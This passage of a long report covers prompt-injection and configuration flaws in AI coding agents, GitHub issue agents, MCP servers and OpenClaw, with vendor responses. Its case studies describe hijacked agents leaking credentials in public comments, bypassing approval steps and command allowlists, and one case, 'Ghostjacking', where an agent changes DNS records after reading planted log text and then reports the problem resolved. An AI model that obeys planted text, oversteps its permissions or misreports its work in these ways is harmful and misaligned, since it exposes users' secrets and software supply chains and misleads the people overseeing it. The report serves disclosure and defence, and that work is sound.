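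Vendors also point to warnings that users accept. The maker of the coding tool Windsurf argued that a dialog asking whether the user trusts a folder's authors partly protected against a data theft flaw. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* objects that a user who answers no loses the assistant altogether. A yes therefore reveals very little about whether the user trusts the authors. Google defended its Gemini CLI tool by saying that users who run it without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. But the researchers who reported a flaw in the tool said it ran without a sandbox by default, according to SC Media.

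Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw as high severity even after accounting for the fact that the victim has to do something, which seems about right. An attack that needs the user's involvement is less likely to succeed, but an agent that can switch off its own approval step is no less defective because of that.

It is less clear whether more approval prompts would solve the problem. AWS fixed its flaws by adding confirmations, but in Kiro these apply only if the user has chosen Supervised mode. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (Vandevanter, 2025) reports bypassing human approval in three agent platforms. Even when a prompt appears, it may not help much, because few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

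Despite their dispute, Brennan and Rehberger both favor enforced limits on what an agent can do. Brennan calls approval prompts a stopgap and concedes that a model's refusal to follow malicious text is only a soft block. Brennan prefers firm limits, such as restricting which websites the agent can reach, though small companies may not put in the work to configure them. Rehberger also advises companies to treat an agent as a potential malicious insider.

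### A year later

Rehberger kept presenting the research after the series ended, including in a December 2025 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hacker conference in Germany. In the slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger (2025) reported that the Copilot and Amazon Q flaws had been fixed but Gemini models still followed instructions in invisible text.

Google's Antigravity coding tool was based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, before the deal. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes finding many of the same problems in Antigravity that November. According to the post, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codex and Google's own Gemini CLI had a better record on security and patching.

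Anthropic changed its position on what counts as a security flaw. According to Rehberger's slides, the company closed a report about an earlier Claude agent that could control a computer, because a disclaimer already warned users of the risk. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic also classed a later report of data theft as a "model safety issue" at first, but then accepted that its reporting programme covered such flaws. Cline, which had not assessed Rehberger's reports, now has a formal *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

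The February 2026 paper warns of a "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to an unsafe practice because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. That June, Rehberger gave an hour-long keynote on the lessons of this work in a session on securing agents at Stanford Security Lab's conference. Some agents could still change their own settings in 2026. In April, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33069 · Codeium · Windsurf* (2026) listed a Windsurf flaw, with a severity of 8.0, that let outside content add a malicious tool to the agent's configuration and run commands.

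Kiro's approval step also failed again. Intezer (2026) reported in July that an attacker could bypass it and run code through a malicious tool configuration. Rehberger had shown AWS an attack through Kiro's tool configuration a year earlier, and AWS had fixed that flaw within three weeks.

Claude Code now has an auto mode that relies less on the user's approval. Willison (2026) doubts that any such mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's instructions present this as a routine step before running the tests. He instead looks for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

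## Coding agents that answer GitHub issues automatically

In most of Rehberger's attacks, a developer first had to ask the assistant to look at something, so AWS and Brennan could argue that the victim had to take part. This argument does not apply to coding agents that run unattended, because a stranger can start one by filing a bug report.

Many open-source projects store and share their code on the website GitHub. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public project, or a pull request (a proposed change to its code). Busy projects receive more of these than their maintainers can comfortably read, so some now use an agent to sort the issues or check the proposed changes. The agent often runs on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows. When someone opens an issue, GitHub starts a temporary machine and the workflow runs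 the agent there.

A coding agent that answers GitHub issues automatically may use the same model and most of the same harness as a developer's assistant, but the attacker decides when it runs. In a GitHub workflow, opening an issue can be enough to start the attack. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary indirect prompt injection, where the attacker has to wait for a victim to run the agent.

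Nobody approves the agent's commands as it runs, so whoever sets up the workflow has to decide in advance what the agent can do. If they allow too much, no later step will catch the mistake. On a public project, an attacker can often see how the agent responded by reading its comments, then reword the issue and try again.

The possible damage is also greater than from hijacking a developer's assistant, which can harm that developer and perhaps their employer. Many projects use GitHub Actions as their build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and release software. These jobs need credentials, including the tokens that let them publish new versions. An attacker who steals a publishing token can send malicious code to everyone who installs the software.

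### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan published attacks called "Comment and Control" on three agents that work with GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The name is a pun on "command and control", the usual term for the servers that attackers use to direct hijacked computers. Guan didn't need such a server because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

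Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt and did not limit the agent's tools. Any command the agent ran could read the credentials supplied to the workflow. When Guan wrote instructions in a title, Claude collected the credentials and posted them in a public comment as a "security finding". They also appeared in the workflow's log, where few people would look. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, notes that an attacker could then change the title back to something ordinary, close the pull request and delete the comment.

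Guan reported the flaw in October 2025, at first showing only that the agent would run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical) and paid a $100 bounty, which is very little for a flaw that severe.

The rating does not indicate how many projects an attacker could have stolen credentials from. Strangers normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project, and by default GitHub withholds credentials from workflows started by a fork's pull request. Guan acknowledges this limit but points out that some projects override it. The attacks through issues are more worrying because workflows that start when someone opens an issue don't have the same protection.

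Anthropic's fix blocked one command that Guan had used. The company also said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection, and it now states in the documentation that the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs". It recommends having a maintainer approve outside contributions before the workflow runs. That would restore some supervision, but the restriction is awkward for a security review tool because pull requests from strangers most need checking.

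Guan did not attempt a full bypass of the fix, but told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). The agent kept far more tools than a code review requires. Guan would have preferred a short list of permitted tools to a growing list of forbidden ones, because when one command is blocked, an attacker can look for another that does the same job.

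For the other two products, Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Gemini CLI Action reads issues and the comments below them. The researchers added text that imitated a trusted section of the prompt, and Gemini published its own API key, the credential that lets software use the model at the owner's expense. Google paid $1,337. According to SecurityWeek, Google responded by adding warnings to the agent's standing instructions, a soft boundary in Bargury's terms, and did not change the agent's tools.

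Copilot Agent was a harder target. It writes code on GitHub's own machines, and a maintainer has to assign it an issue before it starts. Guan hid instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's website doesn't display, so a maintainer would see only an innocent request. GitHub had also built three defences into the software around the model, and all of them failed:

- **A filter that removed credentials from the agent's commands.** It cleaned only the process that ran the commands. Other processes on the same machine still held the credentials, and the agent could read them there.
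- **A scanner that looked for credentials in the agent's code changes.** It recognised them only in their usual form.
- **A firewall that restricted which sites the agent could contact.** It had to allow GitHub, because the agent delivers its work there, and an attacker can read a public project on GitHub as easily as anyone else.

All three defences were hard boundaries, so their failure is more discouraging than that of another filter for suspicious text. Engineers can close the gap in at least the first by keeping credentials off the agent's machine, so that they cannot leak from it. The firewall is harder to fix because the stolen data left through a destination that the product had good reason to trust, as with the Microsoft service in EchoLeak.

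GitHub first closed the report, calling the flaw a known issue that it had been unable to reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, while describing the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

According to Lyons, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or issued an advisory when Guan published. Guan said some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version, so they would keep running it until they updated. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that without a CVE, vulnerability scanners will not flag the problem for these users. The argument for a public notice is strongest for the Anthropic and Google products because projects add these to their own workflows, whereas Copilot Agent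 runs on GitHub's infrastructure, where GitHub can change it for everyone.

Guan calls the work the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across several vendors' agents, but Aikido Security had already publicly described the underlying mistake under the name PromptPwnd. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, cited Aikido's work in February when warning about an agent with the same misconfiguration.

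GitHub later had a related problem with a newer product, Agentic Workflows. Levi reports in *GitLost* that a stranger could post an issue in an organisation's public repository (a project's store of code) and extract data from its private repositories, because the agent followed the stranger's instructions and could open those repositories.

### Meged's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked agents in their makers' own repositories, with the default settings, so that vendors could not blame a customer's poor setup. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged disclosed the findings in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at Black Hat in August.

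Meged found a similar mistake in all three harnesses. One part of the software marks something as safe, and a later part that can do more than the first part allowed for relies on that mark.

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action applied 23 security checks to commands. Meged bypassed them with a command containing text that the checks treated as harmless but the receiving program treated as the location of another program to run. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's general access to the command line. Meged then stole secrets with commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read files.

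After another patch, Meged found a third route, through Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes each one's download count. The agent's requests changed these counts, and Meged could read the stolen secret from them. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic released several patches before assigning CVE-2026-54316.

As with Salesforce's Agentforce, each fix closed one route of attack and left another open. A year earlier, Rehberger had also leaked keys through commands that Claude Code classified as harmless. A list of safe commands is reliable only if its author knows everything each command can do, and even experienced developers rarely know that about common tools. It is easier to be confident in the security of an agent that has no access to a command line or secrets.

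Google itself rated the Gemini CLI flaw (CVE-2026-12537) 10.0, the maximum, so the score isn't one of the NVD's worst-case defaults. As in Copilot Agent, one cause was that secrets removed from one process remained readable in another. Meged also bypassed the limits on which commands the agent could run.

Another cause was how Gemini CLI handled its settings, regardless of what the model read. According to Penligent, a security vendor, this is one of two distinct issues in Google's advisory. Gemini CLI loads settings from the folder it works in, and when it ran unattended, it automatically trusted that folder. If the folder contained a stranger's pull request, the stranger could supply settings that made the harness run malicious code.

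An attacker using this route needs no prompt injection. The harness loads the settings as trusted configuration, so a model that never obeyed a planted instruction would be just as exposed. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) attributes the flaws in all three products to hidden instructions in GitHub issues. That description fits the attacks through issues but leaves out this one, and a company that relied on the description might try to solve the problem with a better filter.

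Google made the larger change needed to fix the flaw, whereas its response to Guan had been much more limited. Gemini CLI no longer trusts a folder's settings in unattended runs unless someone has explicitly chosen to trust them. This can break existing workflows until their owners make that choice.

OpenAI used a two-stage Codex workflow to detect duplicate issues. Both stages shared a working folder, and the second had more authority than the first. Codex reads standing instructions from AGENTS.md, a file in that folder. An attacker could use an issue to make the first agent write to this file, and the second agent would then follow the attacker's text as if it came from the project's owners. Rehberger had warned in 2025 of a similar attack, in which a hijacked agent might change the settings of another agent on the same project.

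Accounts differ on whether OpenAI fixed the problem. Witts writes that vendors have patched all of the vulnerabilities, while ThreatCluster reports that Codex received no product update and that users must change their workflows. Both could be right if they refer to different things. OpenAI protected its own repository by splitting its workflow into isolated jobs. Underhill reports that for everyone else, it documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. A project that copied the old two-stage design therefore remains vulnerable until its maintainers separate the stages.

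Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to ThreatCluster. This is a tiny fraction of GitHub, and the count doesn't show how many of them an attacker could take over. The risk depends more on how many people install what a project publishes, so one vulnerable repository with millions of users could matter more than all the others combined.

### Cline: how an issue title could lead to a tampered release

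On December 21, 2025, the makers of the coding agent Cline, who had not answered Rehberger's reports, added an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Cline had by then passed five million installations. The new agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run any command on the workflow's machine. Anybody with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went directly into its prompt.

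Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, tested the weakness on a copy of the repository, and Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt. At first sight, this might not have seemed disastrous. Cline had limited the workflow's permissions on GitHub, so the agent could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. The publishing tokens belonged to other workflows. Three further design choices connected the agent to them:

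1. GitHub lets the workflows in a repository share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same material again. The issue workflow could write to the same part of the cache that Cline's nightly release workflow used.
2. The nightly workflow loaded software from the cache while it held the publishing tokens. An attacker who had altered the cached files could run code there and take the tokens.
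3. The tokens for test releases also worked for ordinary ones. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher, so it covers everything that publisher offers. On npm, a public registry of software packages, Cline published both kinds of release as the same package.

Cline had followed the principle of least privilege for the agent's GitHub permissions, but had not considered what else the agent's machine could reach. Khan stresses that none of the individual techniques was new. Attackers had tampered with shared caches before, but they first needed a way to run code in the pipeline, and the agent gave that ability to anyone who could open an issue.

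Khan and Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) together give the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries three more times, including a message to Cline's chief executive, and gets only a ticket number |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in ways that suggest tampering |
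| February 9 | Khan publishes. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing its credentials |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. Khan passes this on to Cline |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing token and found no unauthorised releases |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody publishes a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool on npm |
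| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, then withdraws its support for the tampered one and revokes the stolen token |

Khan waited 39 days before publishing, much less than the customary 90, and the post explained the attack while the flaw was still open. This put Cline's users at risk, but signs of tampering had already appeared, so keeping the flaw secret was no longer protecting them. Cline, which had ignored the flaw until then, fixed it within half an hour of the post and later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

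The tampered version installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline describes the addition as benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. But users still received an agent they hadn't asked for, and whoever published the tampered version could have included malware instead. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads in about eight hours. Fewer people were probably affected, because automated systems also download packages. The incident did not involve Cline's code editor extensions, which most of its users have.

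### What is known about the theft

According to Cline's account, the attacker could still publish eight days after the flaw became public because the company, while replacing its credentials, had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked an npm page that listed no active tokens, but that page didn't show the exposed one. Khan had passed on a warning that stolen credentials still worked, and Cline answered that it had replaced them all. Without this ordinary administrative error, the February 17 release would not have happened the way it did.

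The registry's records support the account. StepSecurity found that someone had published the tampered version by hand from a Cline account, without the cryptographic record that normally links a Cline release to its source code and build pipeline. Cline had told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but this rule applied only to releases that went through the pipeline, and anyone with the token could publish directly to npm.

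It is less certain how the attacker obtained the token. Khan recognised the failures in the nightly workflow because they matched a trace left by Cacheract, Khan's open-source tool for demonstrating attacks on caches. This is good evidence that someone had tampered with Cline's cache by early February, but it does not establish how they got in. Khan calls the issue agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Khan writes only that whoever published the tampered release had "presumably" exploited the same flaw.

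Cline is similarly careful in its post-mortem. It explains what an attacker could have done through the issue agent, and separately reports that a third party used a compromised token. But Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed.

Snyk is probably right. The attack Khan described could have reached the token, and the tampering fits the second half of that attack. The anonymous message also fits, because an exposed npm token still worked on the day the message arrived. But anyone who ran code in Cline's pipeline by another method could have left the same traces in the cache. It is established that someone stole a publishing token and used it against Cline's customers, but the claim that the attack began with a prompt injection is a strong inference.

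The uncertainty barely affects what Cline needed to change. It removed the issue agent and stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials. According to Briefly, it also updated its npm publishing to support OpenID Connect, which lets a workflow prove its identity and receive a short-lived credential, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent token. Khan also recommended publishing test releases as a separate package with separate credentials. An attacker who took over the nightly workflow could then have tampered with the test version, but couldn't have used the stolen token against users of the main release.

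## The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools

The agent that sorted Cline's issues used its built-in tools. Many agents also use outside tools, such as a company's database, error logs or cloud accounts, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in late 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the software libraries for building on MCP, a fourfold increase in 2026. As with Cline's tampered release, the download figure doesn't show how many people use them.

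MCP lets a developer write a connection to a tool once and use it with any agent that supports the protocol. But a mistake in a shared library can affect many unrelated products.

### One tool call, step by step

MCP divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* defines the host as the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop. The host includes the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the host that communicates with a server.

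Suppose a developer asks a coding agent what has changed in the payment code since Monday. The agent has access to a server for Git, which tracks versions of code.

1. The client asks the server what tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted arguments, and the host adds these to the model's prompt. The model now relies on text that the server's author wrote.
2. The model reads the developer's question, picks the tool that compares versions, and fills in arguments such as the folder to look in.
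3. The host checks whether the agent may use this tool, and the client passes on the request. The server now relies on arguments that a model wrote, perhaps after reading an attacker's text.
4. The server runs Git with whatever access it has to the computer. The developer relies on it to do only what the description promised.
5. The host adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes an answer. By now the model has read text from anyone who contributed to the code.

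*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification standardises the format of these requests but does not enforce limits on a server's privileges or check that a tool does what its description says.

MCP can fail in three ways. A server or client can contain an ordinary bug. The specification, or an official library based on it, can have a gap or an unsafe default. A tool's description or result can carry hostile text, even if every program works as intended. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry guide, also lists poor input checking and the failure to tell inputs from instructions as separate problems. A software update can fix a bug or an unsafe default, but there is no equivalent fix for hostile text.

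### What 24 CVEs show

In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) studied MCP software flaws, which they thought researchers had neglected in favour of prompt injection. They searched the CVE database for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP and found 119. Removing duplicates and reserved or rejected records left 108.

Most of these had nothing to do with AI, because "MCP" also stands for other things in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. The researchers excluded 72 records that did not clearly refer to the protocol, 8 that mentioned it only in passing, and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed. That left 24 flaws, 11 of them in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers build on.

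Two-thirds of the flaws (16 of 24) were of three familiar types:

- **Command injection (7).** Outside input ends up in a command that the computer runs.
- **Path traversal (5).** A file path leads outside the folder that a program should stay in.
- **Remote code execution (4).** An attacker can run their own code on the machine by some other route.

Poor input validation, which means using outside input without properly checking it, contributed to 18 of the 24 flaws (75%). He and colleagues examined six of the flaws closely and found that none required a new attack technique.

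They also found that 21 of the flaws (87.5%) were rated Critical or High. This probably overstates how severe a typical MCP flaw is. Researchers have more reason to look for serious flaws and to request CVEs for them, and a developer may quietly fix a minor one. The sample is also so small that re-rating three flaws from High to Medium would lower the share to 75%. At least one rating looks wrong. The paper describes a flaw in Anthropic's Git server as Critical, but its reference list gives a score between 8.0 and 8.9, which is High.

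The dates are even less reliable. For 20 of the 24 records, the researchers had only a year, which their software entered as January 1. They acknowledge that this explains a cluster of 14 flaws in January 2025, but they treat another seven in January 2026 as a real burst. By their own figures, at least six of those seven must also have had only a year. Discovery may well have sped up, since the search covered only the first two months of 2026 and still found at least seven flaws from that year, but the dates are too imprecise to show a surge in any particular month.

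The dataset also leaves out CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in the official MCP Inspector tool, and CVE-2025-6514, a critical flaw in a connector called mcp-remote. It omits them even though the paper cites both and states that its filtering kept all known high-severity cases from public advisories.

The number of flaws that become public also depends on how hard people look for them. Sun and colleagues built an automated system that searches a server's code for places where a tool's arguments can reach a dangerous operation, then checks whether an ordinary-language request can lead an agent to trigger it. They scanned 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. These had received 67 CVEs by the time of the paper, nearly three times as many as He and colleagues had found in total.

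The scan found about a hundred flaws in almost 40,000 repositories. The true number is probably higher, because the system searched for only three types of flaw and counted only those it could demonstrate from start to finish. The narrow search also means that the scan cannot confirm the proportions in the smaller dataset.

### An ordinary bug: Anthropic's Git server

Three of the 24 flaws were in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official server for Git. In one, CVE-2025-68144, the server passed some arguments to Git without checking them. Git can do much more than compare versions of code, so an attacker who controlled an argument could misuse the server's access to the developer's files and credentials.

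Another flaw, CVE-2025-68145, affected a safety setting that let a developer restrict the server to one repository. The server did not properly check the requested location against that restriction, so a request could reach other repositories. According to He and colleagues, Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.12.17.

An attacker could exploit the unchecked arguments through prompt injection. But the flaw was in the server, and a proper check there works regardless of what arguments the model sends. A server should treat those arguments as untrusted input, like text that a stranger types into a web form.

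The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes reference servers like this one as educational examples that are not ready for production, and it rules out bug bounties for flaws in them. This saving is questionable because developers learn from these examples and may copy their mistakes.

Clients can have ordinary bugs too. Dive, a desktop application that connects a model to MCP servers, let a specially made link install a server without enough confirmation from the user. Opening the link could give the user's agent tools that an attacker controlled. Dive's developers fixed this by requiring stronger confirmation.

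### An unsafe default: websites that can reach a local server

Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the host. The host can start such a server and exchange messages with it directly, an arrangement called stdio. Alternatively, the server can accept web requests, but only from that computer. Some developers run this second type without a password because outsiders seem to have no way to connect.

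A technique called DNS rebinding can let a malicious website reach an MCP server running on a developer's own computer. After the developer opens the site, its owner changes the site's DNS record to point to the developer's computer. The browser still treats this as the same website, so code on the page can send requests to the local server and use its tools without involving the model.

A server can prevent this by checking which website a request came from. Until version 1.24.0, the official TypeScript SDK left this check off by default, so every server built with the SDK's defaults lacked it. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-66414.

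He and colleagues attribute the flaw to the initial specification, which they argue left such requirements open. But the specification has included the necessary rule, that servers "MUST validate the Origin header", the part of a request that identifies the website it came from. Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468*, an advisory about the Java SDK, quotes this rule, which the SDK had not followed. Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* and *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6* describe the same unsafe default in the Python and Go SDKs, which have since changed it.

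Four official libraries made this mistake, so a test that each library had to pass would probably have helped more than better wording in the specification. The maintainers have since taken a step in this direction. A new protocol requirement cannot become final until the test suite they use to score official SDKs includes a matching scenario.

The practical risk was limited. According to the Python and Go advisories, the attack works only on a server that accepts web requests, runs locally without authentication and keeps the default settings. Servers that use stdio are not affected.

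Not every project has changed its default. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) describes the same weakness in MCP Toolbox for Databases and rates it Critical. The developers added a setting that restricts which hosts the server accepts, but it allows all hosts by default to avoid breaking existing setups. The server prints a warning when it starts. People who never change a default are also unlikely to act on a warning, so many of these servers will probably stay vulnerable.

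A more serious dispute concerns stdio, where the host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in MCP's design that exposed up to 200,000 servers to takeover. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the research led to more than ten CVEs rated High or Critical, in products including LangFlow, Flowise and Windsurf. OX says Anthropic declined to change the protocol and considers developers responsible for checking the input, though Anthropic's only on-record response was the word "expected".

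Anthropic's position is reasonable about the protocol itself, since a host cannot start a program without running it. The danger comes from products that let an outsider influence the command. But so many products make this mistake that a safer default in the official libraries seems worth some inconvenience.

### Hostile text in descriptions and results

In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. As Penligent explains, the model receives the full description, but the user may not see it. The attack can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool, because the host adds the tool descriptions to the prompt before the model chooses a tool. An attacker could therefore use a weather tool's description to tell the model to misuse a different tool that reads files.

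HashiCorp lists two related risks. A server can change its tools after the user has approved them, and a malicious server can override the tools of a trusted one. In both cases, the agent is no longer running what the user approved.

A legitimate tool can also return hostile text. Corgea's *MCP Security Best Practices* lists a prompt injection through GitHub's MCP server among the notable incidents of 2025. Invariant Labs had shown that an issue in a public repository could lead an agent to reveal information from the user's private repositories. GitHub's Agentic Workflows later had much the same problem.

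Researchers from Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, took this further at DEF CON 34 on August 9, 2026. Huntress' *From Black Hat to DEF CON* gives the talk's title as "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was the Exploit". A WAF, or web application firewall, blocks suspicious requests to a website. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how the attack worked on a company that uses Cloudflare, which protects and routes website traffic:

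1. The attacker sends the company's website a request that the firewall will block. The request contains text meant for an AI agent.
2. Cloudflare blocks the request and records it in a log, including the attacker's text.
3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, and the agent reads the log through MCP.
4. The agent mistakes the text for a security finding and "fixes" the problem by changing the company's DNS records. The company's web and email traffic can now go to the attacker.

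In the demonstration, the agent had one connection for reading logs and another for changing Cloudflare's settings. The firewall worked correctly, and the MCP connection passed on an accurate log. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Huntress fairly points out that MCP gave untrusted text a path to powerful tools but did not create the prompt injection.

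Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog and Sentry, two services that record software errors. Websites often expose the keys used to submit error reports, and Tenet found more than 2,700 for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. An attacker can use one of these keys to file a false report containing a harmful "fix". In the Sentry attack, Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read the report and presented the fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then followed Seer's advice and ran the attacker's code. Seer's involvement made the attack more convincing because the advice no longer seemed to come from a stranger.

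The Cloudflare attack succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. That result may not apply to newer models. In the tests Anthropic published that month, no injection succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on.

Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That estimate is based on the 42% that use Cloudflare and the 48% that use Datadog, but using these products does not mean that a company lets an agent read the logs and change settings. Tenet itself identified 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500. This count is more useful, although Tenet could have missed some organisations.

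Tenet reported the attacks to the three companies in June. Tenet says they fixed what they could but acknowledged that they could not block the general attack pattern from their side. A log has to record what an attacker sent to be useful for investigating attacks.

### New rules and who is responsible

According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), the protocol's designers first had in mind a single AI application talking to a local server. As companies began connecting agents to remote services, the maintainers had to add rules about who may access what. *Security Best Practices* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), published with the June 2025 specification, is partly for developers who implement these rules. It warns about confused deputies, in this case servers that an attacker can trick into misusing their access to another service.

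The specification released on July 28, 2026 goes further by requiring clients to check which authorisation server a response came from, if the response identifies one. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, clients also must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another, which makes it harder for a hostile server to obtain credentials meant for a legitimate one.

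Another rule now lets a server ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client, which earlier versions only recommended. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains that users will therefore never get a prompt "out of nowhere". This should make deceptive prompts harder to send, though a malicious server can still wait until the agent calls it and send one then.

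The announcement lists six changes to authorisation but no new rule about hostile text in tool results. He and colleagues had called for mandatory input checks, secure connections and tool permissions that deny access by default. The revision mainly strengthens authorisation, where a specification can set exact requirements, but a rule for which sentences in a log a model should ignore is much harder to write.

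Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers take responsibility for flaws in the specification and the official SDKs, such as authorisation bypasses, injection bugs and leaked tokens. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the others share it and try to release the fixes together. This is sensible for flaws like DNS rebinding, because publishing one fix could alert attackers to the same flaw in another SDK.

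The policy does not cover the thousands of servers that other people have written, and those people must fix their own bugs. It also leaves users to protect themselves from malicious local servers. The maintainers argue that such a server can already run any code because the user chose to start it, and they warn that stdio "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a local server with reduced privileges must enforce that isolation separately.

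The companies that build hosts and their customers bear most of the responsibility for defending against hostile text. Since June 2025, the specification has instructed hosts to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. That helps against tool poisoning, but it would not have stopped the Cloudflare attack, in which a trusted server delivered text written by a stranger. The Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group is working on ways to verify a server's identity and to handle tools that change after approval. Related work would add labels showing how much a host should trust particular content.

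Tenet recommends blocking outbound network access by default and requiring a person to approve every command. It also argues that the real solution is software that monitors an agent's behaviour and stops it before it does harm, which is the kind of product Tenet sells. A company can start with the easier step of separating the two permissions that the Cloudflare attack combined, because an agent that reviews blocked requests doesn't need to change DNS records.

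## OpenClaw, an open-source agent with hundreds of published flaws

The tampered Cline release installed OpenClaw, an agent with many security flaws of its own. The OpenClaw project published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, nearly six a day.

People run OpenClaw on their own computers and instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It runs continuously, remembers earlier conversations and learns new tasks from add-ons called skills. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that it gained 60,000 GitHub stars (public bookmarks) within four days of taking its current name in late January. By March 3 it was the most-starred software project on GitHub.

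OpenClaw's record of published flaws is unusually full because the project can't fix them quietly. Its users run their own copies and need to know when to update. The code is also public, so researchers can compare it before and after each fix.

### How a message becomes an action

Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking OpenClaw to tidy a folder.

1. A channel adapter, the software that handles one messaging app, receives the message and checks whether the owner has approved the sender.
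2. The gateway, a program that connects all the other parts, passes the message on to the agent.
3. The harness builds a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and the instructions in any installed skills.
4. The model requests a command that would move some files.
5. The command policy engine checks the command against the owner's rules. If the rules allow it, the command runs either in a container (a type of sandbox) or directly on the owner's computer.

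A flaw at any of these steps can give an outsider some control over the computer.

### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15 by the part of the system at fault:

| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 119 | 25.3% |
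| Command policy engine | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, which turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
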